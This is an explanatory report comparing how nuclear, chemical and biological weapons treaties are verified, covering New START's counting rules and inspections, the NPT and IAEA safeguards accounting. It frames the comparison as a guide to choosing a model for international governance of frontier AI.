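# Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties compared, and which of them frontier AI resembles

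## Three ways of controlling dangerous weapons

Governments usually group nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. Treaties limit all three, but in very different ways. From 2011 until the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States and Russia counted each other's long-range nuclear weapons under an agreement called New START. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases at short notice and watched the other by satellite. For chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends its own inspectors into military sites and ordinary chemical plants around the world. A convention also bans biological weapons. Almost as many states belong to it as to the OPCW, but it has no inspectors.

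New START capped the arsenals of two states that already had nuclear weapons. The older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is mainly meant to stop other states from getting them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance.

| Treaty | Date | Parties | What it bans or caps | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Signed 2010, in force 2011 | 2 (United States, Russia) | Caps each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not | The two parties themselves | Expired 5 February 2026, no successor |
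| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Opened 1968, in force 1970 | About 190 | Bans nuclear weapons for every party except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | IAEA | In force; 2026 review conference failed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Opened 1993, in force 1997 | 193 | Bans developing, making, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons | OPCW | In force; clearance of old Syrian weapons continues |
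| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Opened 1972, in force 1975 | 189 | Bans developing, making, stockpiling and transferring biological weapons | Nobody | In force; talks on strengthening it continue |

Nobody is negotiating a replacement for New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but their governments have already been holding such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010.

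The NPT's parties meet every few years to review the treaty. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a closing document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). A failed conference doesn't change any country's legal duties, but the conference president called the result "disastrous for this regime". The biological convention has 189 members (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026), and talks on how to strengthen it are in their fourth year, covering verification among other issues. After the August session, the negotiators had five working days left (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026), and a review conference follows in 2027.

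### Holders, capable states and parties

The number of states a weapon involves can mean the number of holders, capable states or parties. A holder has the weapon. A capable state could make the weapon if it chose, whether or not it has done so. A party is legally bound by a treaty. These three numbers can differ greatly and are easy to confuse.

Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the five that the NPT permits, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Only the United States and Russia were parties to New START, but they own the great majority of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. China has never joined an agreement that limits strategic nuclear arms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* cites a US Defense Department estimate that China's stockpile is in the low 600s, nearly triple its size in 2020, and on course to reach 1,000 by 2030. A treaty that leaves out most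 nuclear-armed states can therefore still cover most of the weapons, but whether that is enough depends on how fast the other states are building.

More states could build a nuclear weapon than have built one, though nobody has an exact list. Germany and Japan both enrich uranium for power stations, and neither has a bomb. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements, that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to states with advanced atomic technology. These seats depend on capability, so a state can qualify without owning a warhead.

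Confusing the states that hold a weapon with the states that could make it does the most harm with chemical weapons. Eight states have declared a chemical stockpile to the OPCW: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, so it is wrong to call chemical weapons "many-holder" and nuclear weapons "few-holder". "Many-holder" nearly always means "many capable states", which is the safer phrase. Mustard gas is First World War chemistry, and any state with a chemical industry could make some chemical agent, though nerve agents demand more skill.

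The figure of eight counts only the states that declared chemical weapons. It leaves out several European powers that had chemical arsenals earlier in the twentieth century but gave them up before the convention existed, and a few states that have not joined it. A declaration can also be incomplete. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs left over from Syria's Assad government, which had never declared them, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

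A state can also join a treaty and still hold the weapons it bans. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and went on developing biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme. The number of parties to a treaty is therefore weak evidence of how many governments comply with it.

### The working parts of a treaty

An arms treaty has to set out what its parties must do, what they must report, how compliance is checked, who decides whether a party has cheated, what happens if one has, and how a party can leave. The four treaties differ mostly in how compliance is checked and who decides whether a party has cheated.

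A treaty can cap a weapon or ban it. One hidden weapon proves a breach of a ban, but it does not prove a breach of a cap, because each side may own some, so inspectors need to know the total. New START therefore required each government to send the other regular data on the number and status of its missiles, bombers and launchers. Such a report is called a declaration, which is a party's formal account of its relevant stocks, sites or activities. Inspectors visit sites and compare what they see with the declaration.

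Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep a treaty. States can gather some of this evidence without the other side's help, using satellites, sensors and other equipment they operate themselves. These are called national technical means, and New START obliged each side not to interfere with the other's. Other evidence requires access from the state being checked. Under the IAEA's safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds the challenge inspection, in which one party requests a short-notice visit to a site in another party that it suspects. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state has no right to refuse.

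Russia showed how much inspections matter when it suspended its part in New START in February 2023. It refused inspections and stopped sending data, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The US State Department then reported, year after year, that it saw no sign of Russia breaking out of the limits, but could not confirm that Russia was complying with the limit on warheads. Both findings can be true because satellites can count silos and submarines but can't see how many warheads a missile carries.

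Somebody then has to judge the evidence. New START had a joint commission that decided by consensus, so the accused government could block any finding, and in practice each government reached its own verdict. The IAEA's board can act over the objection of the state concerned. In September 2026 it reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Biological Weapons Convention leaves governments to consult each other about suspected violations.

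The IAEA can report a violation but can't punish it. It passes its findings to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the move. The United States had a simpler response when Russia suspended New START: it withheld its own data and turned away Russian inspectors. That kind of retaliation suits a treaty between two rivals who each want information about the other's weapons. It would matter much less to a small country with no arsenal in a treaty with 193 parties.

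Finally, all four treaties allow a party to withdraw at about three months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. New START also had an end date and has expired. Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT two months after the IAEA's vote, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

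*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody confirms it. At the third, parties can only raise concerns with one another, and at the bottom there is no oversight. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the bottom level, more than at any other. The paper places New START at the top, although its inspectors worked for the two governments rather than an independent body. The count also gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even with these limits, it shows that inspectorates are unusual across the whole record, so the biological convention is less of an exception than it looks beside the other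 three treaties.

One reason is that access that proves a state is keeping its word can also show an adversary something worth exploiting, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors with full access can learn where a missile base is vulnerable or how a drug company makes its products. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information.

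### Dual use, and two ways of measuring it

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. Chlorine, for example, disinfects swimming pools, and the German army released it against the trenches at Ypres in 1915. The term fits nearly everything, including trucks and boots, so an analysis of treaties has to specify in what way a technology is dual use. Two measures help with this.

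Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A pickup truck has low distinguishability because it may belong to a farmer or a militia, and an observer often cannot tell which from an aerial photograph.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Satellite navigation is very highly integrated. Phones, airliners, tractors and guided bombs all depend on it, so restricting it would affect all of them.

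A technology can be common in civilian life and still look different in military use. Aircraft are widely used in civilian life, for example, but a decent photograph is enough to tell a heavy bomber from an airliner, so New START's negotiators could count bombers without involving the airlines. Verification is hard when a technology is widespread and looks the same in either use. Inspectors then have to look closely at a great many sites, most of which have nothing to do with weapons and hold a lot of confidential information.

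### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running a vast number of calculations on data, and the total amount of calculation is called its training compute. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file.

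The vocabulary of arms control applies to frontier AI with one adjustment. Companies often hold frontier models, so the number of holders no longer refers only to states. The terms "capable states" and "parties" keep their meanings.

People who want an international agreement on AI tend to model it on an existing treaty, but they choose different ones. Wan and colleagues see a parallel with biological weapons, because a state can develop an autonomous weapon on civilian hardware. But they discuss only military AI, and frontier models have other uses. Wasil and colleagues conclude from their five cases that any AI agreement will probably need verification as its foundation, since inspections have been vital to the IAEA and the OPCW, and the lack of them has weakened the Biological Weapons Convention.

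The chemical convention may work better than the biological one because it has inspectors, or it may have inspectors because chemical weapons were easier to inspect for in the first place. If the second explanation is right, writing an inspectorate into an AI treaty would not make inspection possible. Choosing which arrangement to follow for AI therefore requires knowing why states accepted such different ones for the three weapons. The reason may be how many states could make each weapon, or how closely its technology is tied to civilian life, so the choice also depends on where frontier AI falls on both scales.

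## The US–Russian nuclear treaties, from SALT to New START

Between 1972 and 2010 Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties on their long-range nuclear forces. For much of that time the treaties counted bombers and launchers, meaning the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles, rather than counting warheads directly. A silo is a concrete shaft that takes months to dig, stays in place and shows up clearly in satellite photographs. A missile submarine has a fixed number of tubes and has to return to port. But a warhead is only about the size of a person, and satellites cannot see it in a bunker or under the nose of a missile.

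| Treaty | What it limited | How the two sides checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Silos and submarine tubes, at roughly existing numbers | Satellites and other national technical means | Ran out in 1977 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, at zero | Inspectors on site until 2001 | United States left in August 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads by formula | 28 short-notice inspections a year, plus a permanent post at a missile plant | Ran out in December 2009 |
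| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, by each side's own definition | Nothing of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Ran out in February 2026 |

### From counting silos to counting warheads

The United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers in 1964, but no agreement followed. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up, and SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, barred both sides from starting new silos. Moscow would not accept foreign inspectors, so each government monitored the other with satellites, radars and other equipment it could operate from outside the other's territory, which was enough to verify the ban on new silos.

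SALT I's freeze on silos did not limit warheads. The United States had begun fitting several warheads to each missile, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years, so both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads in the 1970s while the number of silos hardly changed. The freeze may even have encouraged this, since a government that couldn't build another silo could still put more warheads on the missiles in its existing ones.

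Negotiators found a partial answer in missile tests, because radars can track a test flight and count the warheads the missile releases. SALT II, signed in 1979, therefore counted every missile as carrying several warheads if any missile of its type had been tested with several. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the treaty.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided the counting problem by setting the limit at zero. The two governments destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, and after that even one banned missile was a violation. Soviet leaders also let American inspectors in for the first time. A factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, was hard to verify because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. American inspectors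 lived near the plant and checked what came out of the gate, eventually with a machine that scanned the inside of missile canisters. The Soviet Union got a matching post outside a rocket plant in Utah.

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, added warheads to the count by assigning a number of them to each type of missile. A Trident II, the main American submarine missile, counted as eight warheads even if the navy had loaded only four. This attribution rule let both sides keep counting missiles while stating the totals in warheads. Inspectors could look under a missile's nose to check that it carried no more than its assigned number. The annex on this procedure, the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, let the hosts first prepare the front of the missile for viewing, in the silo or at another place they chose. The U.S. Department of State's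 *START Treaty* also caps throw-weight, the total load that a side's missiles can lift, at 3,600 metric tons, because a government can later add warheads to a big missile that carries only a few.

Unlike START I, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspections, and it let each government decide for itself which of its warheads counted as deployed. Both sides could rely on START I's inspections until that treaty expired on 5 December 2009. For about sixteen months after that, neither had the right to inspect the other's long-range forces.

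### The limits and counting rules of New START

New START's negotiators began with two limits, one on deployed warheads and one on the deployed missiles and bombers that carry them. They later added the limit of 800 on launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Without it, either side could have kept a reserve of empty launchers and filled them in a crisis, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Arms controllers call that breaking out of a treaty. Each government could choose its own mix of forces within the limits and had seven years to meet them.

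New START counted a missile as deployed when it was in a working launcher. If a Russian crew removed one from its silo for repairs, both missile and silo became non-deployed, Russia's count of deployed missiles fell by one, and Russia had five days to notify the United States. The empty silo still counted towards the limit of 800 launchers and heavy bombers. Stored warheads did not count towards any limit, which matters a good deal now that the treaty is no longer in force.

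For missiles, the two sides dropped the attribution rule and counted the re-entry vehicles each missile actually carried. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out that each cone can carry only one warhead, so the number of cones on a missile gives the number of warheads. A cone carrying a conventional explosive counted too, and nobody had to prove what was inside.

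Bombers still had an attribution rule, which counted each as one warhead however many it could carry. Neither air force keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons actually on board would usually have given zero. One was a compromise between zero and a full load. The US analysis also defends the low figure by arguing that bombers are slow and therefore poor weapons for a surprise attack.

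Critics thought New START's rule for counting bombers hid how little the treaty cut. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* compared the new ceiling of 1,550 warheads with the Moscow Treaty's range of 1,700 to 2,200. A government at 2,200 would have to cut almost a third, but one already at 1,700 would lose only 150, or less than nine percent, and the bomber rule might cancel even that. The critics had a point, because the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers, and New START counted that whole force as around 60.

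### Declarations, notices and serial numbers

Every six months the two governments updated a shared database of their missiles, launchers and bombers. It gave the location of each deployed missile and the number of warheads on it, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls a first for an arms control treaty. Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, which its owner applied and could never change.

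Between updates, the two governments sent each other notifications through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The notifications let each side track the other's missiles throughout their lives. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that American analysts knew when to look for it with satellites. The missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between two declared sites. Russia reported when it went into a silo, and an American inspector who later visited the base might check its number against the database.

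The serial numbers made a cap nearly as easy to police as a ban. Every missile had to be listed in the database, so an inspector who found one with an unlisted number had found a breach, even if the total was below the cap.

Each side used satellites for the rest of its monitoring. Neither side was allowed to hide its missiles at test ranges from the other's satellites. The rule didn't cover ordinary shelters and concealment at missile bases, because banning them would have disrupted normal operations.

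### One inspection, from notice to finding

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with working missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, where inspectors checked spare missiles or confirmed that old ones were out of use. START I had allowed 28, but a Type One visit combined two of the older kinds, and Russia had fewer sites left to visit, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* was more critical, and argued that only two of START I's verification provisions had survived relatively intact. One real loss was the permanent American post at the Votkinsk missile factory. After it closed, the United States relied on its own satellites and Russia's 48-hour notices to learn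 what the factory was shipping.

Before an American Type One inspection of a Russian missile base, Washington gave at least 32 hours' notice, naming only the time and airport of arrival. The inspectors came from a list of up to 300 people whom Russia had already had a chance to object to. When the team landed, Russian escorts checked its equipment, which the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* lists down to ten flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape. The escorts could impound any device they thought could do something unconnected with the inspection.

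Within four hours of arrival, the team leader told the escorts which base the team wanted to see. Restrictions on moving missiles at that base then came into force, so the Russian military had very little time to rearrange anything. At the base, the hosts briefed the inspectors on what was there and how many warheads each missile carried. The team leader picked the missile to open only after this briefing.

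The hosts declared how many warheads a missile carried, then exposed its front, with a cover over each cone so that the inspectors could count the warheads without learning their exact shape. The inspectors read the serial number and counted. If the hosts had declared four warheads and said a fifth object was a decoy, the inspectors could hold a neutron detector to it, since the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons and a decoy doesn't.

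If the inspectors counted four, they recorded that the count matched. If something remained unclear, they could ask for a photograph. Once both sides had agreed on the angle, a Russian escort took it with a Russian camera, and both sides signed the print. The team leader could write an objection into the inspection report, and the escort could write a reply. Nobody at the site could declare a violation. The dispute went first to the treaty's joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which met at least twice a year, and then to the two governments.

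Inspectors opened only one missile per inspection, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), but choosing it at random would still make large-scale cheating risky. If a government had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, the chance that ten random picks would all miss them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The government would therefore face a 65% chance of exposure in the first year and 88% over two. The real odds were somewhat lower, because some of the ten yearly visits went to bomber bases. With extra warheads on only one missile in a hundred, the yearly risk falls to about 10%, but so few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between arsenals of this size.

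### What having two parties made possible

New START gave almost every right to both sides. The two countries shared flight data from equal numbers of missile tests, up to five a year. Russia let American officers onto its bases because Russian officers could visit American ones. Each government was both inspector and host, so it could judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

Equal limits worked because the two arsenals were about the same size. SALT I had left the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600 missile silos and the United States with just over 1,000. Its defenders could point to the American lead in bombers and multiple warheads, but Congress disliked the numbers enough to ask for equal limits in any later treaty. From SALT II onwards, both sides had the same limits. An equal limit is easy to defend at home as long as it doesn't force either side to make huge cuts or leave either side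 room to build far more than it has.

With only two arsenals to cover, the negotiators could also write rules for particular hardware. START I counted an American bomber with cruise missiles as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight. New START had three rules for what counted as one missile. If a missile was transported fully assembled in a sealed canister, the missile and canister together counted as one. If it was transported assembled but without a canister, the missile itself counted. The United States moves its missiles in stages, so the first stage of an American missile counted as the missile. One agreed statement concerns bombers awaiting conversion or scrapping at a single air force base in Arizona. It would be very hard to write rules this specific for a treaty with 190 parties.

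The two parties could also retaliate directly against each other, but retaliation in kind works only while the other side still wants what it stands to lose. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States responded in kind, and Russia did not come back. Russia objected to American support for Ukraine, and it evidently cared more about that than about American missile data.

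### The decline, 2019 to 2026

The INF Treaty ended first. The United States accused Russia of building and deploying the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it, and because INF inspections had stopped in 2001, the two sides had no agreed way to settle the question on site. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the United States could not.

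New START nearly expired in 2021. Two weeks after taking office, President Biden agreed with President Putin to extend it by five years, the only extension the treaty allowed. Inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and Britain joined the talks.

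After inspections stopped, the United States soon became less certain about Russian forces. In its report for 2024, the State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists points out that American officials reached this judgment with national technical means alone. Outside monitoring can therefore provide some information even about warheads, but it left officials unsure whether Russia had exceeded the limit. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen from a narrow figure to a range, and cautious commanders ask for more weapons to cover the top of it.

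In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but in January he said in an interview quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped either country's long-range nuclear weapons.

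Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a new treaty. Neither president had approved it when the news broke. A week after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Russia can drop this stated intention without notice, and the United States can't check compliance on the ground.

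The six months passed without negotiations. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The Shenzhen summit in November produced a promise of dialogue with no timetable. Putin said that the summit's declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

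Both countries could now expand quickly, because New START never limited warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load its bombers within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but this would take many months because each boat has to return to port. Increasing the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to at most 800 would take even longer. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and could also load its bombers. If both countries did everything possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation thinks this is very unlikely and expects smaller, gradual increases.

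### China as a third nuclear power

Americans who oppose simply renewing New START argue that it dealt with one rival and the United States now has two. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants China in any new agreement because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". Austin Long, a former Pentagon official for strategic stability, told the Council on Foreign Relations that 2010 and today are "night and day". As China builds more missiles, American planners have more targets to cover, and a ceiling Washington negotiated with only Russia in mind leaves them fewer warheads for each. Long favors adding a modest number of warheads to existing missiles.

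China's arsenal is growing fast but is still much smaller than the American or Russian one. The Pentagon estimates that China has in the low 600s of warheads, including those in storage. That figure isn't comparable with New START's limit of 1,550, which covered only deployed warheads. Counted the same way as China's, the United States and Russia each have around 4,000. Chinese forces could reach parity with American ones by 2035, according to the Council, but that is a projection over nine years.

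On the day New START expired, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being because its nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States or Russia. An equal ceiling for all three countries would either let China build up to it or require the other two to make deep cuts. Inspections would also be riskier for China. A country with a few hundred warheads depends more on an enemy not knowing where they all are than a country with thousands does, so it faces a harsher transparency–security trade-off.

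Beijing has also used talks as leverage in other disputes. It met American officials on nuclear arms control in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Its position may have loosened slightly since, but the evidence is thin. In a single statement, at Shenzhen, President Xi left out China's traditional demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. But Trump said the same morning that China had answered requests to stop building by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons.

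Adding a third party also makes parity harder to agree on. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined (U ≥ R + C), and Russia wants at least as many as the United States (R ≥ U). Then R ≥ R + C, which is possible only if China has no warheads. Long asks for much less than parity with both rivals combined, so the real problem is less stark, but Moscow sees any extra American warheads meant for China as an advantage over Russia. In *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, a Newsweek analysis based on interviews with negotiators, Averre (2026) sees a collision between three sets of contradictory goals. Russia also wants to include Britain and France, which would add two more sets.

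People who favoured an interim deal between Washington and Moscow reply that none of this was a reason to let the existing limits lapse. Putin's offer would have held the two largest arsenals in place while the two governments worked on a longer agreement. Insisting that China take part may be a "poison pill", as the Council puts it, and some experts think separate talks with each rival are more promising. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that a larger American force would solve the problem it is meant for. If the United States adds warheads, Russia and China can add them too, leaving Washington with the same problem and more weapons pointing at it. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants all five of the older nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia resume negotiating a full successor treaty.

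Putin's offer was weak because it included no verification. Some experts see no use in limits that nobody can inspect, and in 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee were already arguing that Russia could not be trusted to keep to New START. An unverified cap still gives each side a number to plan around, and satellites would probably detect a large build-up of missiles or bombers. The cap is much less effective against either country taking warheads out of storage, which is the fastest way to expand its deployed arsenal.

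Inspectors are unlikely to return soon. A contributor to *The Aftermath* and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed that governments use national and commercial satellites to monitor each other's nuclear forces, and cooperate to make the monitoring easier. The Federation of American Scientists says this could verify the numbers of silos, mobile launchers and submarine tubes, and keep track of heavy bombers. Like SALT I in 1972, it would not count the warheads on each missile.

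## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The treaties between Washington and Moscow covered only their own arsenals, but four years before SALT I the two governments had already agreed on a treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, and neither superpower wanted that. They put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and opened it for signature on 1 July 1968. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). That figure includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, because the other parties have never settled whether it left lawfully.

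### The bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles. The non-nuclear states promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to let the IAEA check that they comply. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges parties that have the technology to help the others develop it. Every party undertakes in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Article V offers cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful projects such as digging canals, but no state has ever used this provision.

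The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it first tested a bomb in 1964, but India, which first tested in 1974, did not. Changing the date would require the consent of a majority of the treaty's parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party that sits on the IAEA's board. In practice, India, Israel and Pakistan could join only after dismantling their weapons, as South Africa did with the six bombs it had built in secret before it joined in 1991.

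The inspections are unequal too. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states under three kinds of agreement. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists the eight states with narrower obligations than the rest.

| States | Agreement | What the inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| 182 states, nearly all of them non-nuclear parties to the NPT | Comprehensive | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
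| United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | Voluntary offer | Selected facilities, from which the state may withdraw material |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | Item-specific | Only the particular facilities and materials in the agreement |

Even a comprehensive agreement lets a non-nuclear state take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, because the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy. The state must first promise that the fuel won't go into a bomb and agree arrangements with the IAEA.

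### Why the inspectors follow the material

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron hits them and can keep a chain reaction going. In practice this is either uranium-235 or plutonium. Hydrogen bombs need it too, because a smaller fission bomb sets them off. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A government that wants a bomb must therefore either raise the share of uranium-235 (enrichment) or make plutonium in a reactor and then chemically separate it from the spent fuel (reprocessing).

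Both routes are expensive. More than four-fifths of the money for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium. The physics is now in textbooks, and the explosives and electronics have other uses, but a government still has to make or obtain the fissile material. This makes the material a chokepoint, something every weapons programme needs and outsiders can watch. Some people who want to control AI hope that advanced chips could be a similar chokepoint.

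A chokepoint is useful only if outsiders can detect activity there. Reactors give off heat, reprocessing releases a radioactive gas, and enrichment plants leave microscopic particles that are hard to clean away. Centrifuges, the spinning machines that most modern enrichment plants use, are harder to detect because they draw little power and a hall of them can fit inside a mountain.

The other difficulty is that enriching uranium for peaceful use completes much of the enrichment needed for a bomb. In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 4.5%, a typical level for power station fuel, a plant has to remove about 840 of the other atoms, leaving roughly 155 in total. At 60%, about 12 are left, and removing only about four more brings the uranium to the weapons grade of 90%. These figures ignore the uranium-235 that real plants lose along the way.

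### How safeguards work

Under safeguards, a state first declares its nuclear material to the agency. It also gives the agency the design of each plant so the agency can decide where to measure. Under a comprehensive agreement, the full safeguards procedures start once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they don't cover mining.

Each plant then keeps accounts much as a bank does. The operator records everything that comes in and goes out, and from time to time stops to measure what is actually there. The gap between the books and the measurement is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

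MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero for whole fuel assemblies, since they can be counted. It is almost never zero for powders and liquids, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement is slightly off.

The agency judges whether a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

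Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg in spent fuel and ships out 780 kg. According to its records, 70 kg should remain. The operator measures 62 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

Someone may have stolen enough for a bomb, or the instruments may be inaccurate. The glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 1% for plants of this type, which on 800 kg is also 8 kg. That is one standard deviation, so a plant where nothing was stolen would still show a loss at least this big about one year in six. The agency could cut false alarms to about one year in twenty by setting its alarm at 13 kg, but a theft of 8 kg would then trigger it only about one time in four.

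Bigger plants make this worse. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and 1% of that is ten significant quantities. Closing the accounts more often helps because less material passes through in each period, but accounting alone cannot safeguard a plant of that size.

The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras. Inspectors can seal a container once they have measured its contents. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. If it is intact, the inspectors needn't measure the contents again. Cameras over ponds of spent fuel serve a similar purpose. In 2025 the agency had nearly 1,400 cameras in place and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

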